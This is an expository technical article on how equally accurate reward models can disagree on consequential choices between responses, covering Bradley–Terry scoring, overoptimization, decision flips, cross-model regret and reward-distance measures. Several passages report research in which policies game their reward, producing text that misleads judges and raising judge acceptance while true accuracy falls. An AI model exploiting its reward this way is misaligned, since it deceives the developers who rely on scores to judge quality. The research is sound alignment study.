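# Disagreement between reward models on consequential decisions

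## Reward models and how they steer a language model

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical estimate of how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models because having people judge every response during training would be too slow and costly. They use the score to choose which of several candidate answers a user sees, or to make the language model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. Training with a reward model is still the usual method for qualities that no program can check, such as tact or helpfulness.

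Two reward models can fit the same human judgments equally well and still rank a new pair of answers in opposite orders. The reward model the developer happened to train then determines which answer is favored, often without anyone noticing that another could have reversed the ranking.

### From comparisons to scores

People find it hard to give an answer an absolute mark and easier to compare two answers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a rater who cannot say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate of a pair. So developers collect preference data: prompts with two or more responses each, and a label recording which response the rater preferred. To turn the labels into scores, they mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

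P(y2 preferred to y1) = sigmoid(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1)), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y1 and y2 are the responses, and r is the score. Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to an answer that mentions a dangerous drug interaction and 0.5 to an answer that leaves it out. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82 raters in 100 would prefer the first answer. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.20 if the rater chose the first answer and 1.70 if the rater chose the second. The developer starts from a base model (a pretrained or instruction-tuned language model), adds an output that produces a single number, and adjusts the entire model until the total loss over the preference data is low.

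Only the gap enters the formula, and this has an awkward consequence. Add any constant C(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and it cancels:

(r(x, y2) + C(x)) − (r(x, y1) + C(x)) = r(x, y2) − r(x, y1)

A model that scores the two drug answers 102.0 and 100.5 fits the preference data exactly as well as one that scores them 2.0 and 0.5, however much data there is. This is harmless when one model is used alone, because the choice between answers to the same prompt depends only on the gap between their scores. It matters when two models are compared, because one may give a response 3 and the other −1 even though they agree completely.

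Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum or median of several models' scores is meaningless when each model's scores are shifted by its own constant for each prompt. They add a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. A developer whose models are already trained can instead have each model score the same sample of responses to a prompt, then subtract each model's average over that sample from its scores.

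### Selecting answers and training on them

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy, meaning the language model whose answers are at stake, produces n responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Nobody retrains the policy, yet the answers that come out follow a different distribution from the answers that went in. The usual measure of the difference is the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence): take the responses under the new distribution, ask how many times more probable each has become than it was under the reference policy, and average the logarithm. For best-of-n selection the KL distance is at most

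log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Brute sampling moves the distribution slowly.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The training algorithm samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored well, over and over. To stop the policy from drifting into odd text that happens to score highly, developers commonly subtract a KL penalty, a charge of β for each unit of KL distance from the reference policy π_ref, the language model as it was before this training began. The policy that maximizes average score minus penalty has a known form:

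π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot increase the objective. So r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) must have the same value for every response, and solving for π gives the formula. The constant C(x) drops out here too, because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor.

The scores of the two drug answers discussed earlier differ by 1.5. At β = 1, optimization multiplies the odds of the first answer against the second by about 4.5. At β = 0.5 the factor is about 20, and at β = 0.1 it is more than three million. With a weak penalty, a modest difference in score makes the model almost certain to give the first answer rather than the second, whether or not the first is better. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

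### Overoptimization

When a policy is optimized hard enough for a high score, some of the gain comes from errors in the score. Past some point true quality falls while the score still rises, which researchers call overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of those labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score during optimization.

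The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n selection and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that value of d the whole gain over the starting policy is gone. They chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data both improved the gold score. A KL penalty helped no more than stopping early, because the gold score at a given KL distance was the same with or without it, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

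*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the setup with current models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best attainable gold score grew slowly, roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy. As M went from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rose only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The paper's theory implies that the KL distance over which a developer can usefully optimize grows only with log M. The pattern still held, though a little less closely, when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The experiments tested selection and reweighting of sampled responses; they did not train a policy or use human preferences.

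Many developers now replace the purpose-built scorer with a judge, a language model that grades the response. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a much larger gold judge, then trained policies against them. With judges that output a score directly, the gold score eventually fell at every judge size, as in earlier work. Bigger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. With judges that reason in writing before they score, the gold score kept rising to the end of training, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to produce text that misled the gold judge too. A gold model can expose only the proxy errors that it does not share. Gao and colleagues had said that the main limitation of their own design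 was that it did not cover the gap between the gold labels and what people actually want.

Mathematics avoids this problem because the true answer is known. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school-level word problems, using as the reward the verdict of a judge that had no reference answer. In the worst pairings, accuracy collapsed. Under a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate on unseen problems rose from 68% to 100% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. Under a 7-billion-parameter judge, its acceptance rate rose from 47% to 58% and its accuracy stayed at 33%. Accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any pairing, so there was no useful early phase like the one Gao and colleagues saw. These policies are very small, and when Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the smaller one made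 no detectable progress, though it did not collapse either.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that a judge looking at a finished answer without a reference measures plausibility. Making the judge commit to its own answer first cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. So the finding that score and quality diverge has held up well since 2022, although the pattern of quality first rising and then falling has not held up everywhere.

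### Missing evidence and divided raters

A gap near zero between two scores can come from rater disagreement or from a lack of relevant training data, which is a form of epistemic uncertainty. If 52 raters in 100 prefer the more formal of two wedding toasts, the correct gap is 0.08, and ten thousand more labels would only confirm that the raters disagree. For a question about a rare drug interaction, with nothing like it in the preference data, pharmacists might agree unanimously on the better answer. But the reward model is extrapolating, and a second model trained on the same data may extrapolate the other way. A few hundred well-chosen labels could reduce this uncertainty.

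An ordinary reward model does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) stress that a single Bradley–Terry score includes no measure of its own uncertainty. They add that the usual labels also discard information, because they record only which response won, whether the preference was 51% or 99%. A split that looks like a difference in taste may also have other causes. Zhao lists fatigue, unclear instructions and uneven expertise, alongside real differences in values, as influences on preference labels. The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to score each response with several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores differ. Two good models should both rate the wedding toasts as nearly equal, but they may disagree widely on the drug question.

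### Plausible models and consequential decisions

A reward model is plausible if the available evidence gives no good reason to reject it in favor of another. The evidence is usually held-out accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs on which the model scores the preferred response higher. On 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a score of 71% is not good evidence that a model is better than one at 70%, and both remain plausible.

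A decision between responses is consequential if reversing it would cause material harm, because of which answer the user receives, what behavior training reinforces, or whom the answer affects. Choosing the wrong wedding toast does little harm, but choosing an answer that omits a drug interaction could put someone in hospital, and reinforcing that answer could teach the policy to omit such warnings in general. Held-out accuracy counts these errors equally, as one misranked pair each.

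Accuracy is still useful for judging reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used test set for reward models, reports that accuracy on it strongly predicts results in best-of-n selection, although results in reinforcement learning also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models by corrupting different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produced was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. These correlations are high enough to rule out bad models using accuracy, but models of similar accuracy still produced widely different policies.

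One reason is that accuracy is averaged over ordinary pairs, while optimization selects extreme responses. If the policy produces a certain kind of bad response once in 1,000 samples and one reward model badly overrates it, that kind of response appears in about 0.2% of test pairs, so it can lower that model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. In best-of-1,000 selection, it appears for 63% of prompts and is chosen nearly every time it appears. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a general proof that pairwise error across all problems does not limit how much reward can be lost.

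Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly, if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. A less accurate reward model with wider gaps between those scores can improve the policy more in the same time. Which reward model works best therefore depends on the policy, which a fixed test set doesn't take into account.

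Two judges trained by Liu and colleagues agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on test data, scoring 89.3 and 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The first has 8 billion parameters and reasons before scoring, while the second has 14 billion and scores directly from a written rubric. Policies trained against the first ended with very high gold scores, though the scores alone don't show how the policies achieved them. Policies trained against the second collapsed. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy can also select different responses. They trained 25 reward models per task that differed only in random seeds, and the largest ones for summarization scored 71.4% on held-out pairs, give or take 0.8. Yet two of these from different pretraining runs picked a different best-of-16 summary more than half the time. Telling such models apart requires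 measuring how often they would select or reinforce different responses (decision flips) and how much reward, by one model's scores, is lost by optimizing for the other (cross-model regret).

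## Measuring disagreement by the decisions it changes

The obvious way to compare two reward models is to correlate their scores, but a high correlation can hide complete disagreement. Suppose two models each score three responses to each of two prompts:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 10, 11, 12 | 12, 11, 10 |
| Prompt B | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |

Across all six responses, the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.95. But for each prompt, model 1 ranks first the response that model 2 ranks last. The correlation is high only because both models score prompt A's responses about ten points above prompt B's, and no system has to choose between responses to different prompts. The ten-point gap may just be the arbitrary constant that training leaves undetermined for each prompt.

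The remedy is to subtract each model's average score for the prompt before correlating. For both prompts, one model's scores become −1, 0, 1 and the other's become 1, 0, −1, so the correlation falls to −1.

### Correlation within real prompts

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a milder form of this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. GPT-5 judged four answers to each prompt on a scale from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference quality scores that came with the data. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers and 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so most of the agreement was about which prompts had good answers.

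Choosing the judge's favorite found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a random choice. It captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice, a share that Landesberg calls recovery. Five judges tested on a smaller sample of 500 prompts showed the same gap between the two correlations:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
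|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is within six points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge. We would expect this if the two sets of scores were jointly normal within each prompt. With a correlation of r, an answer two standard deviations above average on one scale is, on average, 2r standard deviations above average on the other, so selecting by the first scale captures a share r of the gain available on the second. Of the two middle judges, GPT-4.1-mini has the higher within-prompt correlation but the lower recovery, though with 500 prompts that could be noise.

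Ties caused some of the loss in the main experiment. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied. When Landesberg had the judge compare two answers directly, recovery on 7,000 pairs rose from 21% to 61%, though 500 of those pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflates both figures. In a stricter best-of-4 test that accounted for the extra comparisons, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately. An ordinary reward model outputs a continuous number and almost never ties, so ties are mostly a problem for judges.

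Two further results show how easily a developer could be misled. Recalibrating the judges' scores with a function that kept their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery essentially unchanged. Adding the unhelpful answers to the main test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, though the judge had become no better at telling good answers apart. A comparison of reward models should therefore use responses that the policy in question would produce, and leave out those that are easy to reject.

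### Counting reversed choices

The simplest measure that works within prompts is the pairwise flip rate, the share of response pairs that the two models order in opposite ways. Without ties, Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation, equals 1 minus twice the flip rate, so it is 1 for identical rankings, 0 when half the pairs flip and −1 for opposite rankings. Both measures count a swap between the ninth and tenth responses as much as one between the first and second. Best-of-n selection uses only the top response, so a better measure for that purpose is how often the two models pick the same one.

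Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, measured all of this for three open reward models: UltraRM-13B and two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1. The language model Qwen3 produced ten responses to each of 300 prompts, which gives 45 pairs per prompt. The values of tau below follow from the flip rates.

| Models compared | Reversed pairs, of 45 | Flip rate | Kendall's tau | Same top response |
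|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen | 18.13 | 40.3% | 0.19 | 19.7% |
| UltraRM and Skywork-Llama | 13.95 | 31.0% | 0.38 | 35.7% |
| Two random rankings | 22.5 | 50% | 0 | 10% |

Replacing UltraRM with Skywork-Qwen would change the response chosen in best-of-10 selection for four out of five prompts. Even the two models in the closer pair, which agree on 69% of comparisons, choose different responses for nearly two-thirds of prompts. The flip rate understates the effect on selection because the top response has to beat nine others, and a reversal against any one of them changes the choice.

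These models were trained on different preference data, so some disagreement is expected. They may also differ in quality. *RewardBench 2* gives Skywork-Qwen 78.4 points and Skywork-Llama 73.1, a gap too wide to treat the two as equally plausible on that test. But many decisions can flip without either difference, since different random seeds were enough in the summarization models of Eisenstein and colleagues.

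A serious weakness of counting flips is that every flip counts the same. If two wedding toasts are almost equally good, the models may rank them in opposite orders over a difference of only 0.01, and the user loses almost nothing by either model's scores. In another flip, the first model may pick the answer that the second model scores lowest.

### Cross-model regret

Cross-model regret measures the size of the loss. Let π1 and π2 be the policies optimized for model 1 and model 2, and let J2 be the expected reward by model 2's scores. The regret is

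J2(π2) − J2(π1)

which is what model 2's score loses when the developer optimizes for model 1 instead. The two policies must lie at the same KL distance from the reference policy. Otherwise the regret would partly reflect how hard the developer had optimized each one. At equal KL distance, π2 has the highest J2 of any policy, so the regret cannot be negative.

The raw figure is in model 2's units, which are arbitrary. Dividing by the gain that optimizing for model 2 would have brought gives the normalized regret:

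[J2(π2) − J2(π1)] / [J2(π2) − J2(π_ref)]

A value of 0 means that optimizing for model 1 raises model 2's scores as much as optimizing for model 2 directly. A value of 1 means that optimizing for model 1 doesn't raise those scores, and a value above 1 means that it lowers them. Landesberg's recovery is 1 minus this quantity, with the reference scores in place of model 2's, so the GPT-5 judge's normalized regret was 0.79.

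In prompt A of the example above, suppose the reference policy produces the three responses equally often, so that J2(π_ref) is 11. Hard optimization for model 2 yields the response that model 2 scores 12, and hard optimization for model 1 yields the one that model 2 scores 10. The normalized regret is (12 − 10)/(12 − 11) = 2. Gentler optimization gives the same value because the two policies are mirror images, so J2 is as far above 11 for one as it is below 11 for the other. Values greater than 2 are possible if model 1 favors a response that model 2 scores very low.

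Regret is asymmetric. Take a question about a dangerous drug interaction, with three possible answers:

| | Warns of the interaction | Omits it | Is off the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −3.0 |
| Model 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

Model 1 ranks the answer without the warning first, but only by 0.1. By its own scores, switching to model 2's choice loses that 0.1 out of an available gain of 1.4, a normalized regret of 0.07. By model 2's scores, switching to model 1's choice gives up the entire available gain of 1.5, a normalized regret of 1.0. A symmetric measure such as the flip rate records one reversed pair out of three, but doesn't show that model 1 scores the two choices almost equally while model 2 scores them far apart. A developer should report the regret in both directions. Neither value shows which model is right, and the regret can be zero if both models make the same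 mistake.

Without normalization, results from different models are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues also used one reward model to guide text generation and another to score the result. Their reward-reshaping method raised the score by 0.31 when UltraRM guided and Skywork-Llama scored, but only by 0.06 when Skywork-Qwen guided and UltraRM scored. They suggest the second gain was smaller because that pair disagrees more. This may be true, but the two gains are in different models' units and came from different decoding methods.

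### Estimating regret from one pool of responses

For best-of-n selection, nobody needs to train anything to measure cross-model regret:

1. Draw n responses to each prompt from the reference policy and score all of them with both models.
2. Find y1, the response that model 1 scores highest, and y2, the response that model 2 scores highest.
3. Record the loss r2(y2) − r2(y1), and the available gain, r2(y2) minus the average of r2 over the pool.
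4. Average the losses and the gains separately over all prompts, then divide.

Dividing prompt by prompt instead could let a prompt with nearly equal responses dominate the result, because its denominator would be tiny. Prompt-level constants drop out in step 3. Afrin and Shihab show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) that these constants change how far a score overstates quality but not the regret from selecting among a prompt's responses.

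One large pool also covers every smaller n. If a pool of N responses contains no ties, the response that ranks jth from the bottom is the best of a random subset of n with probability

C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator counts the subsets that contain this response and otherwise only lower-ranked ones. Averaging r2 with these probabilities, once under model 1's ranking and once under model 2's, gives the regret at each n up to N, so a developer can see whether the regret grows as selection becomes more intense.

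The same pool can also approximate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The developer gives each response i a weight w_i proportional to exp(r1(y_i)/β), following the formula for the ideal policy, and scales the weights to sum to 1. The weighted average of model 2's scores estimates J2(π1), and the KL distance is approximately the sum of w_i log(N·w_i). The developer then repeats this for model 2 and adjusts each model's β until the two distances match. The estimate becomes unreliable when a few responses have most of the total weight, and the estimated distance cannot exceed log N, which is about 4.2 for a pool of N = 64 responses. For a policy with a larger KL distance, the developer has to train one policy against each model and score samples from both policies with both models.

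The result still ignores how serious an error would be on each prompt. Reward gaps don't correct for this, because they reflect how many raters would prefer an answer, whether the question is about a toast or a drug. The severity of an error has to come from outside the reward models, for example from a rating of how much harm a wrong answer to the prompt could do. One then multiplies each prompt's loss and available gain by this severity, c(x), before averaging.

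Suppose 95 of 100 prompts ask for toasts and 5 ask about drugs, and each has an available gain of 1. The loss is 0.1 on each toast and 1.0 on each drug question. Without weights, the normalized regret is 14.5/100, or 0.15, and the two models look nearly interchangeable. If an error on a drug question is weighted 100 times as heavily, the regret is 509.5/595, or 0.86. Where only one direction of error is dangerous, such as leaving out a warning, the weight can depend on which response replaces which as well as on the prompt. Whether real reward models disagree most where errors do the most harm is a separate empirical question.

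### Distances between reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning took up a harder version of the problem before it arose for language models. A robot passes through many states, and its reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a reward for each transition from state s to state s′ by action a. The usual test of a learned reward function was to train a policy on it and watch what the policy did. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) objected that this test cannot distinguish a bad reward function from a failure of training. A bad reward function can also pass the test. If a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks them A, C, B, the robot goes to A as the user wants, but chooses C, the worst outcome, when A is unavailable. Similarly, reward models that agree on the top response may no longer agree when the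 policy stops producing that response.

Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares two reward functions directly. It treats them as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to every state and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Adding such a term is called potential shaping, and it never changes which policy is best. After discounting, the amount added when the robot enters a state cancels the amount subtracted when it leaves, so over a long run the total reward changes only by an amount that depends on where the robot started.

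EPIC first puts each reward function into a standard form, a step known as canonicalizing:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the reward for entering s′, it lowers the rewards for leaving s′ by a matching amount, so the average reward for leaving s′ cancels the change. The other terms cancel the change for s and any overall constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, which removes the effect of scale. It reports the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones.

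Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret. If D is the EPIC distance, the loss by R1 from using the best policy for R2 is at most

16 · K · ‖R1‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R1‖ is the overall size of the reward function and K measures coverage: no transition may be more than K times as common under the optimized policies as in the set used for the comparison. They also point out that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the robot does, all policies earn the same, and even opposite reward functions cause no regret.

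Since EPIC draws states independently, it compares reward functions on transitions that cannot happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a household robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function isn't trained on such transitions, so its scores for them are arbitrary and distort the distance. Their measure, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps EPIC's second step and its allowance for shaping and scale, but draws the next states from a model of the environment. For learned reward functions in simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. The paper gives no regret bound.

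*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticizes both EPIC and DARD. Its main complaint is that EPIC's bound compares the loss with the size of the reward function instead of the difference between the totals earned by the best and worst policies. When the rewards are huge but that difference is small, the bound can permit losing all of it, even at a small EPIC distance. EPIC can also give a positive distance between two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment. DARD has a similar fault. In a three-state loop where actions make no difference, it can give a positive distance between two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions.

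STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that treats one more kind of change as harmless. Rewards may move among the possible next states as long as the expected reward of each action stays the same. One way to canonicalize is to fix any policy π, with V(s) as its expected future reward from state s, and compute

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is a next state drawn from the real environment. The next steps are to divide the result by its overall size and measure the distance d between the two normalized functions. Skalse and colleagues prove that if R2 rates policy πb at least as highly as πa, then moving from πa to πb costs, by R1's scores, at most

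U · (max J1 − min J1) · d

where U is a constant for the environment and the bracket is the range between the best and worst policies. They also prove a matching lower bound: some such move costs at least a fixed fraction of d times the range. This doesn't contradict Gleave and colleagues, because each STARC distance belongs to one environment. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

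On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between measured distance and actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC measure most similar to them in construction. Estimates are less precise in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement, the estimated distance was 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, which should have been 0, and 1.71 between opposite ones. The estimates still ranked the reward functions as expected.

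### What carries over to language models

When a reward model scores a whole response, each episode has one state, the prompt, and one action, the response. Potential shaping then only adds a constant for each prompt, which cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. With the reference policy as π, STARC's canonicalizing step subtracts that policy's average score for each prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation and measuring distance as EPIC does then gives √((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation within prompts. So the distances from robotics measure the same thing here as Landesberg's simpler diagnostic. The two models in the opening example are at distance 1, the maximum.

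Doubling all of a model's scores changes nothing in best-of-n selection, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as halving β. Comparing policies at equal KL distance removes this difference. Rescaling the scores on only some prompts still affects training, because it changes how much of the optimization goes to those prompts, but it doesn't change which response best-of-n selects.

DARD's treatment of transitions doesn't apply to single responses, although it would matter for agents that receive rewards at many steps. Its lesson about where to measure disagreement still applies. Two reward models may disagree wildly about random strings of characters, but this hardly matters if the policy never produces them.

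The guarantees carry over in principle, but they become very weak. For best-of-n selection one can derive a simple bound. Center both models' scores within prompts and scale them to a standard deviation of 1. Selecting by model 1 yields at least as high a score by model 1 as selecting by model 2 does. The regret therefore cannot exceed the average gap between the two models' scores on the responses that model 1 selects, plus the average gap on those that model 2 selects. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits each of these averages, and together they give

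regret ≤ 2 · √(n²/(2n − 1)) · √(2(1 − r))

The first root reflects how unevenly selection reweights the reference policy's responses, and the second is the typical gap between the models over ordinary responses. For n = 16 and r = 0.95, the bound is 1.8 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the gain from best-of-16 selection is also about 1.8 standard deviations, so even at a within-prompt correlation of 0.95 the bound doesn't guarantee that any of the gain is kept. If the two models' scores were jointly normal, the actual regret would be only 5% of the gain. The worst case is when the models agree on almost everything but differ sharply on the few responses most likely to be selected. A correlation computed over ordinary responses can't rule this out, which is a good reason to measure the regret directly.

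### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

Developers could ignore disagreement between two equally accurate reward models if held-out accuracy determined how good the resulting policy would be. The evidence suggests that accuracy predicts results fairly well for best-of-n selection. *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between its scores for 113 reward models and their results in best-of-16 selection, averaged over tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. However, those models ranged widely in quality, and a correlation over a wide range is little help in comparing two models that score nearly the same.

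In reinforcement learning, the link is much weaker. The same study trained policies against 17 reward models and found that the benchmark helped identify the poor ones. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they matched the policy's model family and training prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not match and failed to improve the policy.

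Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models, small by current standards at 1 to 3 billion parameters, against 13 reward models each, and treated another reward model's scores as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They saw similar trends with a different reward model as the standard, with other prompts, and with a GPT model judging the trained language models, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one choice of standard.

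The ranking of two reward models can depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared policies trained against 4-billion-parameter judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict. The policy trained against a judge with special training for the task peaked at a rating of 803, on a scale based on head-to-head comparisons, but had dropped to 501 by step 460. At that step, the policy trained against a judge without the special training was at 542. When the judges gave only a verdict, the policy trained against the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout.

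Shang and colleagues suggest that the link is weak because some of the misranked pairs that lower a model's accuracy barely affect training. A response that scores below the policy's current average generally loses probability, and how far below it scores matters little. Errors on responses that the policy almost never produces also have little effect. Some errors even help. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre but more likely one had 0.8, and all the others had −1. Training on the true rewards concentrated probability on the mediocre response and stalled there, while training on a reward function that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 led directly to the best one.

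They therefore tried a modified accuracy that doesn't count a misranking as an error when all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4. Cross-model regret has a similar advantage, since it ignores disagreement about responses that neither model would select. But an estimate of it from a pool describes the policies that ideal optimization would reach. The simulation shows that real training can take very different routes under two reward functions that share the same best response. Before choosing between two reward models for a long training run, it is therefore worth training a policy briefly against each and scoring both policies with both models.

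## Why two reward models of equal accuracy differ

Two reward models with the same held-out accuracy misrank the same number of test pairs, but not necessarily the same pairs. They disagree on a pair whenever one is right and the other is wrong. If both are 70% accurate, each misranks 30% of the pairs. They disagree on none of the pairs if their errors are identical, 42% if their errors are independent, and 60% if they have no errors in common. Researchers use the term model multiplicity when several models perform equally well overall but behave differently on individual cases.

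Two reward models can differ in their random seed, sample of preference data, base model, or labelers. Experiments have varied each of these separately but measured the effects in different units, so we can compare their sizes only roughly.

### Random seeds

The seed determines the starting values of newly added weights and the order of the training examples. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from Gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. All ten used the same settings and the same data, about 50,000 preference pairs merged from eight public datasets. Their scores varied widely even for a correct answer to the question of who created Superman.

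They then scored the preferred responses in RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, and calculated the variance of the ten scores for each response. The variances ranged from 3 to 14. In each of the four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning), the mean variance was above 4 and the median was above 3. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large on this scale because a 2-point gap between two responses corresponds to a prediction that 88% of raters will prefer the higher-scoring one.

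Some of this spread could come from the arbitrary constants in each model's scores, which don't affect any choice. To check, Banerjee and colleagues subtracted each model's score for the rejected response from its score for the preferred one, and calculated the variance of that difference across the ten models. If the models had differed only by such constants, the variance would have been zero for every pair, but it was substantial in all four categories. However, subtracting scores doesn't remove differences of scale. If one model's differences were all twice as large as another's, the variance could be large even though the two models ranked every pair the same way. A count of the pairs that the models ranked differently would have settled this, but the study doesn't include one.

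The spread can also be wide when the choice is not in doubt. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) report that the ten models together were 95.6% accurate on Chat, 81.8% on Reasoning, 55.9% on Safety and 44.5% on Chat-Hard. The mean variance exceeded 4 even on Chat, where accuracy was highest.

The ten models were less independent than ten separately trained models would be. To save computing, Banerjee and colleagues trained one complete model until its loss reached 0.3, then attached nine more output layers, froze everything else, and trained only the ten output layers for half a pass over the data. All ten shared the same internal representation of the text and trained on the same examples together, so they differed mainly in their starting values. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex for an output layer this simple, so there are no separate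 local minima for training to settle in, and longer training would probably have brought the ten models closer together. However, the design leaves out all the variation that comes from retraining the rest of the model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found frequent disagreement between reward models that differed in their pretraining seeds.

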